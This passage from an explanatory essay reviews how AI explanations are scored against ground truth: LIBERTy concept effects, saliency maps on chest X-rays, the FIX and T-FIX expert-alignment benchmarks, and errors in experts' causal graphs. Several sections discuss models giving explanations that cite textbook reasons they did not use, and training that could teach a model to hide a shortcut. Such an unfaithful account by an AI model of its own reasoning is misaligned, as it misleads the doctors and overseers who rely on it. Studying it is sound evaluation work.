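One exception is GPT-4o's score for race in the nurse interviews, which is 0.724, well above the true effect of 0.484. The equations may explain why. They code race as a number from 0 to 3, and each step directly lowers the risk of violence by 0.2. But each step also shifts the nurse's department by 0.4 on the department scale, where each step raises the risk by 0.5. This adds the 0.2 back, so the two paths cancel out, apart from rounding. A model that responded to department but not directly to race would therefore show a larger total effect of race than the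 outcome does. GPT-4o responds strongly to department, with a score of 1.203.

So these scores can't be read as measures of prejudice. In one published pair, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care, because the equation for department includes gender. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to the word "female" needs to measure the direct effect of gender, holding department fixed.

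Rewording can also inflate the scores. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They recommend comparing every concept change with a paraphrase that alters about as many words. With this comparison, only 5 of 120 tests in an earlier study of medical models still showed a significant effect of gender or style. Yang and colleagues still found clear gender bias when models guessed occupations from biographies.

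LIBERTy's sensitivity scores have no such baseline, even though GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for each change. Taking absolute values makes this worse, because random increases and decreases add up instead of canceling as they would in a CaCE. Llama's scores are nearly identical for seven different concepts, as we would expect if its outputs changed mostly because of the rewording.

### What the experts contribute

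LIBERTy's causal graphs draw on experts' knowledge through published studies, which suggested the variables and many of the arrows. No doctor or nurse drew the graphs, and Toker and colleagues wrote the equations. They argue that the graphs don't have to match the real world, because the benchmark tests whether explanations describe the AI model.

A neurologist might object that light sensitivity doesn't cause headaches and that migraine causes both. If that is right, the benchmark is less realistic, but the explained model's outputs on the two posts, and so the difference between them, stay the same. This is an advantage over clinician-written criteria for judging explanations, where an error makes the answer key itself wrong.

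The graph still determines which second post the benchmark compares with the first. If the graph has an arrow from light sensitivity to headache, the second post omits both symptoms. Without the arrow, it omits only light sensitivity. Both comparisons measure the model correctly, but they measure different effects. A method that edits only the named symptom would better match the comparison made without the arrow. An error in the graph can therefore change which method ranks first, even though every measured effect is valid in the invented world. Repeating the evaluation with some arrows removed would show how stable the ranking is.

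### Synthetic texts and leaking changes

GPT-4o wrote all of LIBERTy's texts. Toker and colleagues reply that language models now write a growing share of real text, but people may still describe a symptom or a career differently from GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also one of the five explained models, and in that case its inputs are texts it generated. None of the five is newer than 2024, and three are small classifiers, so the rankings may not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026.

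Changing one concept in a text can also change details that should have stayed the same. In one published pair of job applications, only the applicant's socioeconomic background should change, from low to medium. The new statement also says the applicant led teams and raised client engagement, which the original doesn't mention. A model that grades the second applicant higher may be responding to the leadership. One pair doesn't show how common this is, but the job applications also did worst in the human check, with 84.7% of concept values present and a plausibility rating of 4.07. Unintended changes like these could also favour matching over editing, since other texts by GPT-4o may contain the same associations.

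Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a partial remedy in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. When GPT-4o changed a text's sentiment, it nearly always corrected typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the two effects. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the text again, back to its original sentiment, and compared the two rewrites, neither of which had typos. This works if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and have a separate, additive effect on the score. LIBERTy already gets most of this benefit because GPT-4o writes both texts, but neither design removes a leak that comes with one particular value, such as leadership with a medium background. Methods that use generated counterfactuals could adopt the double rewrite, since they usually compare an original with another model's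 edit.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extended concept effects to prose explanations by checking whether they mention the concepts with large measured effects on the model's answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) used this measure on multiple-choice questions about social bias and found that edits can also leak mechanically. Editing a person's description sometimes rewrote the answer options, so that the same choice appeared under a different option. The paper therefore rewrote every question with neutral labels, such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" for individuals.

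### Later work in 2026

Two later projects measure the effects of edits without an SCM of the world. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, used LIBERTy's medical posts but not its graph. They had each of three newer models, including Gemini 2 Flash, name the concepts that separate the diseases. They then used many edited posts to estimate a causal graph of how those concepts lead to the model's diagnosis, rejecting any edit that missed its target or changed more than one or two other concepts. This filter limits unintended changes, but it relies on the explained model itself to identify which concepts changed. No known graph of a model's reasoning exists to check the estimate against, so they tested whether it was stable and predicted the model's outputs.

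Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, started from real conversations. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to write claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

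Another AI model judged these claims, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the explained model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its judgments. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the true claims.

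## What do benchmarks built on experts' criteria show?

LIBERTy's makers wrote its causal structure, and no expert had to judge an explanation. Other researchers ask experts what a good explanation should point to, then score explanations against the answers. Havaldar and colleagues use the term expert alignment for how well an explanation's claims match what people in the field consider relevant. The experts usually supply regions of an image or lists of facts, which are much easier to get than a full causal graph.

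### Regions marked by radiologists

CheXlocalize, a dataset of chest X-rays released in 2022, is an early example. Two radiologists drew reference outlines around ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three other radiologists marked the same images to show how closely a human expert matches the reference. Evaluators compare both sets of markings with a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that influenced a model's output.

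In the first tests, all seven methods of making saliency maps located disease less accurately than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists' on average. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

The gap persists in newer work. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on images from others. On 520 findings that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the outline 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. A low hit rate may come from the network rather than the explanation method, as Baniecki and colleagues showed by retraining networks.

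Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible map is a sign that the prediction is right, which is more useful for a hospital to know. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the picture, and checked whether this separated correct alarms from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the map measure scored 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks at the training hospital, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the map measure rose to 0.62 for one network, but confidence still did better, and adding the map measure to a detector based on confidence never raised the score by more than about 0.01.

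The chest is a coarse target, since a map can fall entirely within it and still highlight the wrong lung. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about maps that closely match a radiologist's outline. But nobody has such an outline for a new patient, so a hospital that wants an automatic warning has to use something like the coarse measure.

### Groups of pixels and words

Experts in other fields don't reason about single pixels or words either. A surgeon talks about the gallbladder, and a cosmologist about clusters of matter and the voids between them. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, therefore score groups of inputs. If an input has d pixels or words, and a method divides them into groups, the score is

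FIXscore = (1/d) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

Here aᵢ is the average expert alignment of the groups that contain input i, or 0 if no group contains it. When experts have marked regions, a group's alignment is its highest overlap with any one of those regions. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the group and the region, divided by the number in at least one of them.

For example, an eight-pixel picture might show the gallbladder in the first four pixels and the liver in the last four. A method returns two groups of pixels, the whole liver and half of the gallbladder. The liver group has an overlap of 1, so its four pixels get 1 each. The gallbladder group has an overlap of 0.5, so its two pixels get 0.5 each. The other two gallbladder pixels get 0. The total is 5, and the score is 5/8, or 0.625.

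Two of the six tasks in FIX use marked regions, and the other four instead use a formula based on experts' knowledge. For maps of matter in the universe, for example, a group gets a high score if it is almost entirely void or almost entirely cluster.

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with experts. Their results also show that the scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. On images from gallbladder surgery, a baseline that puts the whole picture into one group got the top score, 0.46. By the formula, its score equals the share of the picture that the largest marked organ fills. SAM, a large model built to pick out objects in images, scored 0.36. On the maps of matter, random groups scored 0.55 and the best method scored 0.56.

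FIXscore also has no term for a model's prediction, and several of the methods compared divide up the input without using any model of the task. The benchmark tests whether a method produces units that an expert would recognise. An explanation could use those units, but a group of features that matches the heart perfectly is no evidence that a model used the heart to make its prediction. For the chest X-rays, Jin and colleagues had another model outline the anatomy instead of experts, because they couldn't find a dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines.

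### From prose to a number

T-FIX (Havaldar et al., November 2025, revised 2026) applies the idea to explanations that language models write. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. Ten experts (five surgeons and clinicians, three cosmologists and two psychologists) settled on a list of criteria for each task. Each criterion is a short statement of something an expert would consider. One of the nine criteria for sepsis is that a lactate level of at least 2 mmol/L indicates poor blood supply to the tissues and a higher risk of death.

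A language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring in four stages:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other.
2. It rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims pass.
3. For each criterion, it collects the related claims and rates them as a group: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
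4. Each claim takes the highest rating among its groups, and a claim without a group gets 0. The final score is the average over all the claims, including the rejected ones.

In symbols, with n claims and sᵢ for the rating of claim i,

T-FIXscore = (1/n) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and gives four reasons.

| Claim | Why it gets this rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate is 4 mmol/L | Fully matches the lactate criterion | 1 |
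| The patient is elderly | The criterion is an age of at least 65, and the claim gives no age | 0.5 |
| The platelet count is raised | The relevant criterion concerns low platelets | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | The record contains no such observation | 0 |

The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

The grouping in the third stage came from the experts. An early version rated claims one at a time, and the experts objected that some evidence counts only when combined with other evidence. SIRS, the checklist for inflammation, requires at least two signs. A fever alone is a partial match, but if the explanation also mentions a heart rate of 130, both claims can get full marks. The first version also scored in steps of 0.1, but nobody could say what separated a 0.4 from a 0.6, and the experts' feedback led to the three-step scale.

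The fourth stage takes each claim's highest rating, so weak matches with other criteria don't lower a good claim's score. For example, a raised heart rate is central to SIRS but only loosely related to some other criteria, so averaging its ratings would lower its score.

The formula does not reward completeness. The model in the example would have scored 1 if it had stopped after the lactate level. In the terms used for structure matching, T-FIX measures precision but not recall. Havaldar and colleagues measure breadth separately, by how evenly models draw on the criteria across a whole task. They find that tasks with higher scores tend to show a more even spread, but describe this only as a correlation.

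### Scores by field

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 100 examples per task. They used a plain prompt and three others that told the model to reason in steps, question itself or break up the problem. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 24 combinations of model and prompt, and the six models' average score with the plain prompt.

| Task | Criteria | Lowest | Highest | Average, plain prompt |
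|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the universe from maps of matter | 6 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Type of astronomical object from its changing brightness | 7 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Politeness of messages between Wikipedia editors | 19 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 18 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Safe and unsafe regions in gallbladder surgery | 9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Imminent cardiac arrest from a heart trace | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
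| Sepsis within 12 hours | 9 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The elaborate prompts didn't reliably raise scores, and asking the model to question itself often lowered them. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 Pro's score on emotions fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Part of the drop may come from the instruction to describe the questions and answers, because sentences about the process match no criterion but still count in the average.

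The low medical scores may reflect both harder clinical reasoning, as Havaldar and colleagues suggest, and stricter criteria. One criterion for emotions is whether the overall tone is pleasant or unpleasant, which almost any sensible explanation will satisfy. Most of the sepsis criteria have numerical thresholds, and several combine measurements. When the sepsis experts reviewed the ratings, they said that clinical reasoning in practice is more flexible than such scoring rules. Because the criteria differ in strictness, the gap between 0.44 for sepsis and 0.89 for emotions doesn't measure how much worse the models explain sepsis.

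### Good explanations of wrong answers

A model's explanations can score high even when its answers are wrong. On a task that involved sorting astronomical objects into 14 types, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the plain prompt was correct 3.6% of the time, worse than random guessing, yet its explanations scored 0.63. GPT-5-mini's explanations scored highest on that task, at 0.89, and its answers were correct 19% of the time. A model can cite what an astronomer would look at, such as an object brightening quickly and fading slowly, and still name the wrong type.

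On sepsis, where half the patients were high-risk, the order was reversed. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score (0.56) and the lowest accuracy (59%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score (0.36) and the highest accuracy (65%). The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

Across all the tasks and prompts, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between score and accuracy. Most correlations were weak or statistically insignificant. With 100 examples, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so they could have missed a weak link. Even so, a well-aligned explanation isn't a good reason for a doctor to trust the answer. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar result with heat maps, although the two measures are very different.

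### How well the scoring works

Havaldar and colleagues checked the pipeline on 35 explanations, five per task, which contained 295 claims. Six annotators, two per explanation, judged each stage as accurate, partly accurate (worth half a point) or wrong.

| Stage | Accuracy | Agreement between annotators (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Filtering and grouping | 0.87 | 0.40 |
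| Rating against criteria | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Values near 0.4 indicate modest agreement, and sepsis had the lowest value of the seven tasks, at 0.35. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had trained. They also co-wrote the paper and were checking a pipeline their own team had built.

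The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and mostly agreed with the ratings. Some of their objections were to claims that GPT-5-mini had rated too generously. For example, it gave full marks to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supported one type of supernova, although many short-lived objects fade that way. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger annotation study would have been better.

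T-FIX also reports that the rankings were largely consistent when part of the scoring was repeated with two other language models as judges. That holds for the maps of matter, where all three judges put the two Claude models last. The rankings were less consistent for the surgery task, where GPT-5.2 Pro came first of six with one judge, second with another and last with GPT-5-mini, the judge used for the main results. Small differences between models on T-FIX may therefore reflect the choice of judge more than the models themselves.

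### A list of relevant facts is not a causal graph

The items on the sepsis list all help to predict sepsis, but they would go in different places in a causal graph. Old age may make a patient more vulnerable to infection. Low blood pressure and high lactate are consequences of the illness. SIRS and three other criteria are scores that combine several signs. An early order for antibiotics or a blood culture is a clinician's reaction.

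The list also omits the causal links between signs. One explanation might state that infection lowered the patient's blood pressure and that this raised the lactate. Another might mention low blood pressure and high lactate as two unconnected warning signs. Both can get full marks because the criteria cover only the signs.

In interviews with Havaldar and colleagues, the sepsis experts complained that the models cited risk factors, which are not diagnostic criteria and which, they said, have no causal relationship with sepsis. Yet the list doesn't separate the two. Its first criterion is advanced age, a risk factor, and the wording sounds causal: age "markedly increases susceptibility to rapid sepsis progression". The experts' claim is also too strong, since some risk factors are causes. An evaluator who wanted causal ground truth would have to go back to the experts and ask whether each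 item is a cause.

Some criteria also overlap with the rule that labels a patient high-risk. Both include antibiotics or blood cultures, as well as worsening organ function, and the rule's third condition, fever, counts towards SIRS. An explanation based on these criteria partly restates the researchers' definition of a case. They are good reasons for predicting the label, but they wouldn't help explain why the patient became ill.

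### Textbook reasons

Like other forms of criteria matching, T-FIX scores an explanation using the input, the prediction and the explanation's text, without checking what drove the prediction. Suppose experts' criteria for organ failure include blood pressure and lactate, and the model that relies on the referral-hospital marker makes a high-risk prediction. If its explanation cites low blood pressure and high lactate, and both are in the record, it can score 1. If the explanation also states, correctly, that the record comes from the referral hospital, that claim matches no criterion and the score drops to 2/3.

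Havaldar and colleagues propose expert alignment alongside faithfulness, which they call necessary but insufficient because an expert also needs reasons that can be checked against the principles of the field. This is a fair defence of the measure, since a doctor can verify a lactate level in seconds but can do very little with "the patient looks distressed" when no one recorded any distress. They also suggest that a low score may mean an explanation relies on things experts consider irrelevant, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the model relied on the relevant ones. This limitation will matter more if developers follow another of their suggestions and train models to write expert-aligned explanations. Training on this score alone would teach a model to leave the hospital marker out of its explanations, whether or not it stopped using the marker.

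There is some evidence that models' explanations and answers draw on different parts of the input. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. An attribution method ranked the question's words by their influence on the answer and by their influence on the explanation. For the larger model on common-sense questions, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.18, where 1 would mean they were identical. It averaged 0.32 for the best of the five explanations and 0.05 for the worst. The correlations were about the same for right and wrong answers, so checking accuracy wouldn't have exposed the mismatch.

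These figures depend heavily on the attribution method. Admoni and colleagues got the 0.18 with LIME, while a gradient-based method gave 0.42 for the same model and dataset. Also, the words that influence how a model writes an explanation are not quite the same as the reasons the explanation states. The experiment makes it plausible that a model can give reasons it didn't use, but it can't show how often that happens in T-FIX, which tested much larger models.

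### Experts who edit a machine's draft

To save the experts time, Havaldar and colleagues had o3, a language model from OpenAI, search the literature and draft a list of T-FIX criteria with citations for each task. The experts then removed, added and reworded criteria over at least two rounds. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

That figure has two possible explanations. The draft may have been good, which is likely enough for a subject like sepsis, where much of the list consists of published scoring systems. Or the experts may have been anchored, meaning that their judgment stayed close to the draft they were shown. Anchoring would be especially hard to notice in omissions, because an expert will probably object to a false statement, but nothing on the page prompts them to think of a missing one.

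The final lists show that the experts engaged with the drafts. One criterion for cardiac arrest concerns changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart trace, and ends with the remark that a link to cardiac arrest is "rare but possible". This reads like a specialist's correction, but it might also be a small case of anchoring on the draft, because an expert starting with a blank page might not have listed a rare sign.

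A cleaner test would have a second group of experts write their own lists before seeing any draft. Rodrigues and colleagues ran a workshop that came close to this, and its list of confounders overlapped only partly with the list from the literature. The task was different, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 90%, but it suggests that experts working independently can differ a good deal from a literature review.

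Havaldar and colleagues say that more experts would have made their criteria more robust, and they built the pipeline so that users who disagree with the criteria can substitute their own. Their instructions for adding a new field are less cautious, because a language model drafts the criteria and having an expert vet them is optional. A user who skips the vetting would get a score for expert alignment without involving any expert in the field.

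## How reliable are experts' beliefs about causes?

Having an expert check an answer key helps only if the expert is right. Experts can be wrong about causes in several ways, with different effects on a score. The patient in the earlier example has infection level 2, blood pressure 65 and lactate 4. Each step of infection lowers blood pressure by 10, and each point of lost pressure raises lactate by 0.1. The table shows what Pearl's procedure gives for this patient if the expert makes a single mistake.

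| Mistake | What the expert believes | Lactate without the infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | The true model | 2 |
| Missing arrow | Infection doesn't affect blood pressure | 4 |
| Reversed arrow | Lactate affects blood pressure, not the other way round | 4 |
| Indirect cause stated as direct | Infection also raises lactate directly, by 1 per step | 0 |
| Wrong strength | Each step of infection lowers blood pressure by 20 | 0 |

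The infection raises lactate by 1 per step through blood pressure. An expert who adds a direct arrow of the same size counts this effect twice. An expert can also draw an arrow where there is no effect, such as one from fever to lactate.

How much a mistake matters depends on the scoring method. If an evaluator asks only whether infection is a cause of high lactate, the experts who got 0 still give the right answer, but those who got 4 don't.

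### Missing and false arrows

Health researchers often draw causal graphs from their own knowledge and seldom explain why they included an arrow. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, found 234 studies from 1999 to 2017 that reported using such graphs. Only 144 made a graph available, and only eight of those cited any evidence for including an arrow. The median graph had 12 variables, and the median share of possible arrows drawn was 46%, so researchers typically assumed that more than half of the possible direct effects were absent. The share ranged from 12% to 100%, which probably reflects researchers' habits as well as their subjects. The lack of cited evidence doesn't prove that the graphs were wrong, but it made them hard for readers to check.

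Data can reveal some of the arrows missing from an expert's causal graph. If fever has no effect on lactate and infection is their only link, then fever and lactate should be unrelated among patients with the same level of infection. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) proposes a test of whether data contradict a given graph and tries it on simulated experts, including one who knows every arrow among some of the variables and guesses the rest.

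Experts' omissions can also spoil an analysis that uses good data. Causal discovery algorithms estimate a graph from data, and users can forbid arrows that an expert considers impossible. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) constructs a case in which wrong advice of this kind makes a standard algorithm return three connections that don't exist and miss all three that do. More data would not help, because the algorithm uses its early results to decide which tests to run later and how to read them. The case is a worst case built by hand, so it doesn't show how often experts do such damage. The paper suggests letting the expert's guess influence the order of the tests without replacing any of them.

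Asking several experts makes it less likely that a causal link will be overlooked. In *Belief Miner* (Salim, Hoque and Mueller, 2024), five people independently drew causal networks of climate change using the same 34 items, such as "increasing CO2" and "more intense heatwaves". Three were climate scientists with at least ten years of experience, and the other two co-wrote the paper. The group then gave each possible link from one item to another a credibility score. Links in everyone's network got 3 and links in nobody's got 0. The group discussed the rest and gave them 1 or 2.

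Salim and colleagues used these scores as ground truth for judging the public's beliefs, and their scoring rules show how ground truth can contain errors that no expert believes. More than 1,000 arrows are possible among 34 items, and an arrow that nobody drew scored 0 even if nobody had considered it. When only some experts drew an arrow, its score depended on the number of steps between the cause and the effect, so a well-established but indirect cause could score lower than a direct one.

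The wording of the items caused a further problem. Members of the public often drew arrows from "increasing solar radiation" to higher temperatures or stronger heatwaves, with 95 votes in the first round. Salim and colleagues call this a bogus cause because solar radiation isn't actually increasing. But stronger sunlight would warm the Earth, so the arrow is causally correct. An expert asked to draw arrows needs to know whether to judge if a cause would produce an effect or if the cause is currently happening.

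### Direct and indirect causes

Even an expert who knows everything can produce a wrong graph if the questions are badly chosen. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Order*, give the example

smoking → lung damage → respiratory disease

An interviewer who wants to build this graph might ask an expert about each pair of variables separately. The expert says that smoking causes lung damage, that lung damage causes respiratory disease, and that smoking causes respiratory disease, so the interviewer draws an arrow for each answer. All three answers are correct, but the arrow straight from smoking to respiratory disease is false because the effect goes through lung damage. When asked about that pair, the expert had no way of knowing that lung damage was also a variable in the graph.

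The structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts missing, false and reversed arrows, is therefore 1. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that a perfect expert who answers questions about pairs of variables in isolation will add one false arrow for every indirect effect in the graph. For example, if pollution and smoking each cause cancer, and cancer causes both breathlessness and a positive X-ray, the true graph has four arrows and four indirect effects, so the perfect expert's graph would have eight arrows.

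They therefore recommend asking experts for a causal order, a ranking in which every cause comes before its effects. The false arrow from smoking to respiratory disease doesn't change the order, which remains smoking, lung damage, respiratory disease. Topological divergence measures the errors in an order by counting the true arrows that point backwards in it. The perfect expert's divergence is always 0. If another expert put respiratory disease before lung damage, the divergence would be 1.

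Divergence and SHD can differ widely. Vashishtha and colleagues simulated graphs with six variables, which can have at most 15 arrows, and found some with a divergence of 0 and an SHD of up to 14. An evaluator who grades experts by SHD could therefore fail an expert who made no mistake about what causes what.

A causal order is enough for some purposes. If there are no unmeasured confounders, a researcher can estimate a treatment's effect from observed data by adjusting for all the variables that come before the treatment in the order. In the antibiotics example, the researcher would adjust for severity but not for blood pressure an hour later. Asymmetric Shapley values also need only an order. But an order doesn't show whether an infection damages organs directly or only through blood pressure, so it can't serve as ground truth for direct effects. Vashishtha and colleagues note that counterfactuals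 may also need the full graph.

### Asking about three variables at a time

Real experts make mistakes, and separate answers about pairs can contradict each other. Someone might say that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A. No causal order fits those answers. Vashishtha and colleagues designed the triplet method to prevent this:

1. Form every possible group of three variables.
2. Ask the expert to draw the arrows within each group, without loops.
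3. For each pair of variables, take the majority answer from all the groups that contain it, and ask a better expert to settle ties.
4. If loops remain, remove the arrows with the least consistent votes, then read off the order.

The rule against loops helps because it excludes some wrong answers. Once an expert has said that A causes C and C causes B, they can no longer say that B causes A. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that the rule lowers the average error rate, assuming among other things that all possible graphs of three variables are equally likely.

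The researchers designed the method mainly for language models but also tried it on 15 people with undergraduate-level training in science or engineering. The table shows averages for four well-known test graphs, with three people answering for each.

| Graph | SHD, pairs | SHD, triplets | Loops, pairs | Loops, triplets | Divergence, triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 4.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
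| Survey | 6.33 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia-M | 11.67 | 11.33 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |

The triplet method removed the loops, but the comparison favours it because the researchers, standing in for a domain expert, supplied the correct answer when votes tied. The participants weren't experts in the subjects of the graphs, so the results are better evidence about the way of asking than about how often doctors are wrong.

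The cancer graph has four indirect effects, so a perfect expert asked about pairs of variables would have a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 4. The participants' SHD was close to that, at 4.33, and their causal order contained no errors, so much of their apparent error may have come from being asked about pairs.

Triplets wouldn't have helped the perfect expert here. Pollution and breathlessness appear together in three groups, with cancer, smoking or the X-ray as the third variable. Only the group with cancer shows that the effect is indirect. In the other two, the perfect expert would draw a direct arrow from pollution to breathlessness, so the vote would be two to one for a false arrow. To find out which effects are direct, an interviewer has to show the expert all the variables that might lie between the cause and the effect.

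### Reversed arrows

Loops in an expert's causal graph are evidence of reversed arrows. If the true graph has no loops, at least one arrow in each loop the expert draws must be false or point the wrong way. Participants who answered about pairs of variables in Asia-M produced three loops on average.

When an expert gets the direction of a cause backwards, observational data often can't reveal the mistake. If infection lowers blood pressure and low blood pressure raises lactate, then infection and lactate are unrelated among patients with the same blood pressure. The same would be true if high lactate lowered blood pressure and low blood pressure caused infection, so someone has to know the direction already or do an experiment to find it.

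Hu and van der Pas (2025), in *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs*, suggest that experts may know which variables are directly connected without being sure of the direction of the effect. In their simulations, they generated random graphs with 6 to 20 variables, kept every connection but assigned the directions at random, and used the resulting graphs to choose which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect. The choice was valid in only 13% to 34% of cases, depending on the size of the graph. A real expert would do better than random, but the simulations show that knowing every connection is not enough to choose the right variables reliably.

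This agrees with the experiment by Michiels and colleagues on simulated cells, where reversing arrows lowered the score of a graph-based explanation much more than adding false ones did.

### Wrong strengths

Experts find it harder to say how strong an effect is than to say which of two effects is larger. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues studied this in *Experiences with Eliciting Probabilities from Multiple Experts* (2012), using a network for detecting classical swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. The network had 32 variables and needed more than 1,100 probabilities, all supplied by one Dutch expert. They then asked 38 pig experts in six other countries for some of the same probabilities and collected 58 complete sets of answers, half about tear marks and half about snivelling. The table shows three of the probabilities.

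| Probability | Dutch expert | Range in other countries | Average in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks in a pig with early swine fever and no other infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Snivelling in a pig with an infection of the upper airways | 0.20 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Snivelling in a pig without that infection | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.30 |

For snivelling, every answer from abroad was higher than the number in the network. According to the Dutch expert, an infected pig is 20 times as likely to snivel as an uninfected one. With the averages from the other countries, the ratio is about 2.5, so a vet who used them would learn much less about whether a pig is infected from seeing it snivel.

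The experts agreed much better on comparisons. Of the 29 who gave both numbers for snivelling, 28 thought it at least as likely with an airway infection as without. This comparison is easy, since guessing would give the expected answer about half the time. A harder one involved the chance of tear marks in four situations, which the researchers had ranked in advance from general veterinary knowledge. Of 29 experts, 18 (62%) gave numbers in the expected order. Four different numbers in random order would match it about 4% of the time (1 in 24).

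Some of the spread in the numbers may have come from misunderstandings. The average for the first probability in the table was 0.21 in one country and between 0.56 and 0.75 in the other five. A recording of the meeting suggested that a poor translation had led the experts in that one country to estimate the chance that the sign would be absent. If so, their average for its presence would be 0.79, close to the other countries' averages. The same experts said that the disease doesn't exist in their country. The Dutch expert, by contrast, had worked on the network for more than two years and could ask about anything unclear.

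If experts' estimates of causal strength are this uncertain, an evaluator who uses them for effect matching should rely more on whether an explanation ranks the effects correctly than on the size of its error on each effect. The uncertainty affects structural counterfactuals more, because they require a number for every arrow.

### Testing graphs on a known effect

Usually nobody knows the true effect that an expert's graph is meant to help estimate. Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, found a case where researchers are fairly sure of it. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart medicines, some patients received a placebo. Taking a placebo regularly should have little or no effect on survival, so any large difference in survival between patients who did and those who didn't probably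 comes from confounding.

Debertin and colleagues built several causal graphs for this question, using different rules for including variables and arrows. They used each graph to decide which variables to adjust for. When they adjusted only for patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, the estimates were similar across graphs but all biased, so their agreement was not evidence that they were correct.

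The choice mattered more when Debertin and colleagues also adjusted for characteristics that changed during the trial. With that adjustment, the best results came from a graph whose makers had started with factors that predict death. Debertin and colleagues recommend that people drawing a graph by hand start by listing everything that might predict the outcome. This is practical advice for interviewing experts, but it is based on one effect in one trial.

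### Twenty years with a disputed answer key

The best-known expert causal graph used to test algorithms comes from cell biology. In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues published measurements of 11 signalling compounds, mostly proteins, in thousands of individual human immune cells. They had treated some of the cells with chemicals that block or activate particular compounds. Biologists already had a consensus network of how these compounds affect each other. It took about two decades to assemble from many experiments, according to *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij and Heskes, 2013).

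Developers of causal discovery algorithms have used the data ever since to test whether their methods can recover the network. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) lists more than a dozen works that did so, the latest from 2025. But researchers disagree about what the network is.

Mooij and Heskes count 18 expected arrows. Sachs and colleagues' own algorithm missed three of these, reversed one and added two, so its output has 17. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses a reference graph with 17 arrows, while *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) and *MissNODAG* (2024) use 20. One likely reason is that some researchers take the algorithm's 17 arrows as the truth and others add back the three it missed. In either case, part of the "expert" reference graph would come from an algorithm that analysed the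 same data. Deleting one of the original 18 arrows to break a loop also leaves 17, so two papers that use 17 arrows may be using different graphs.

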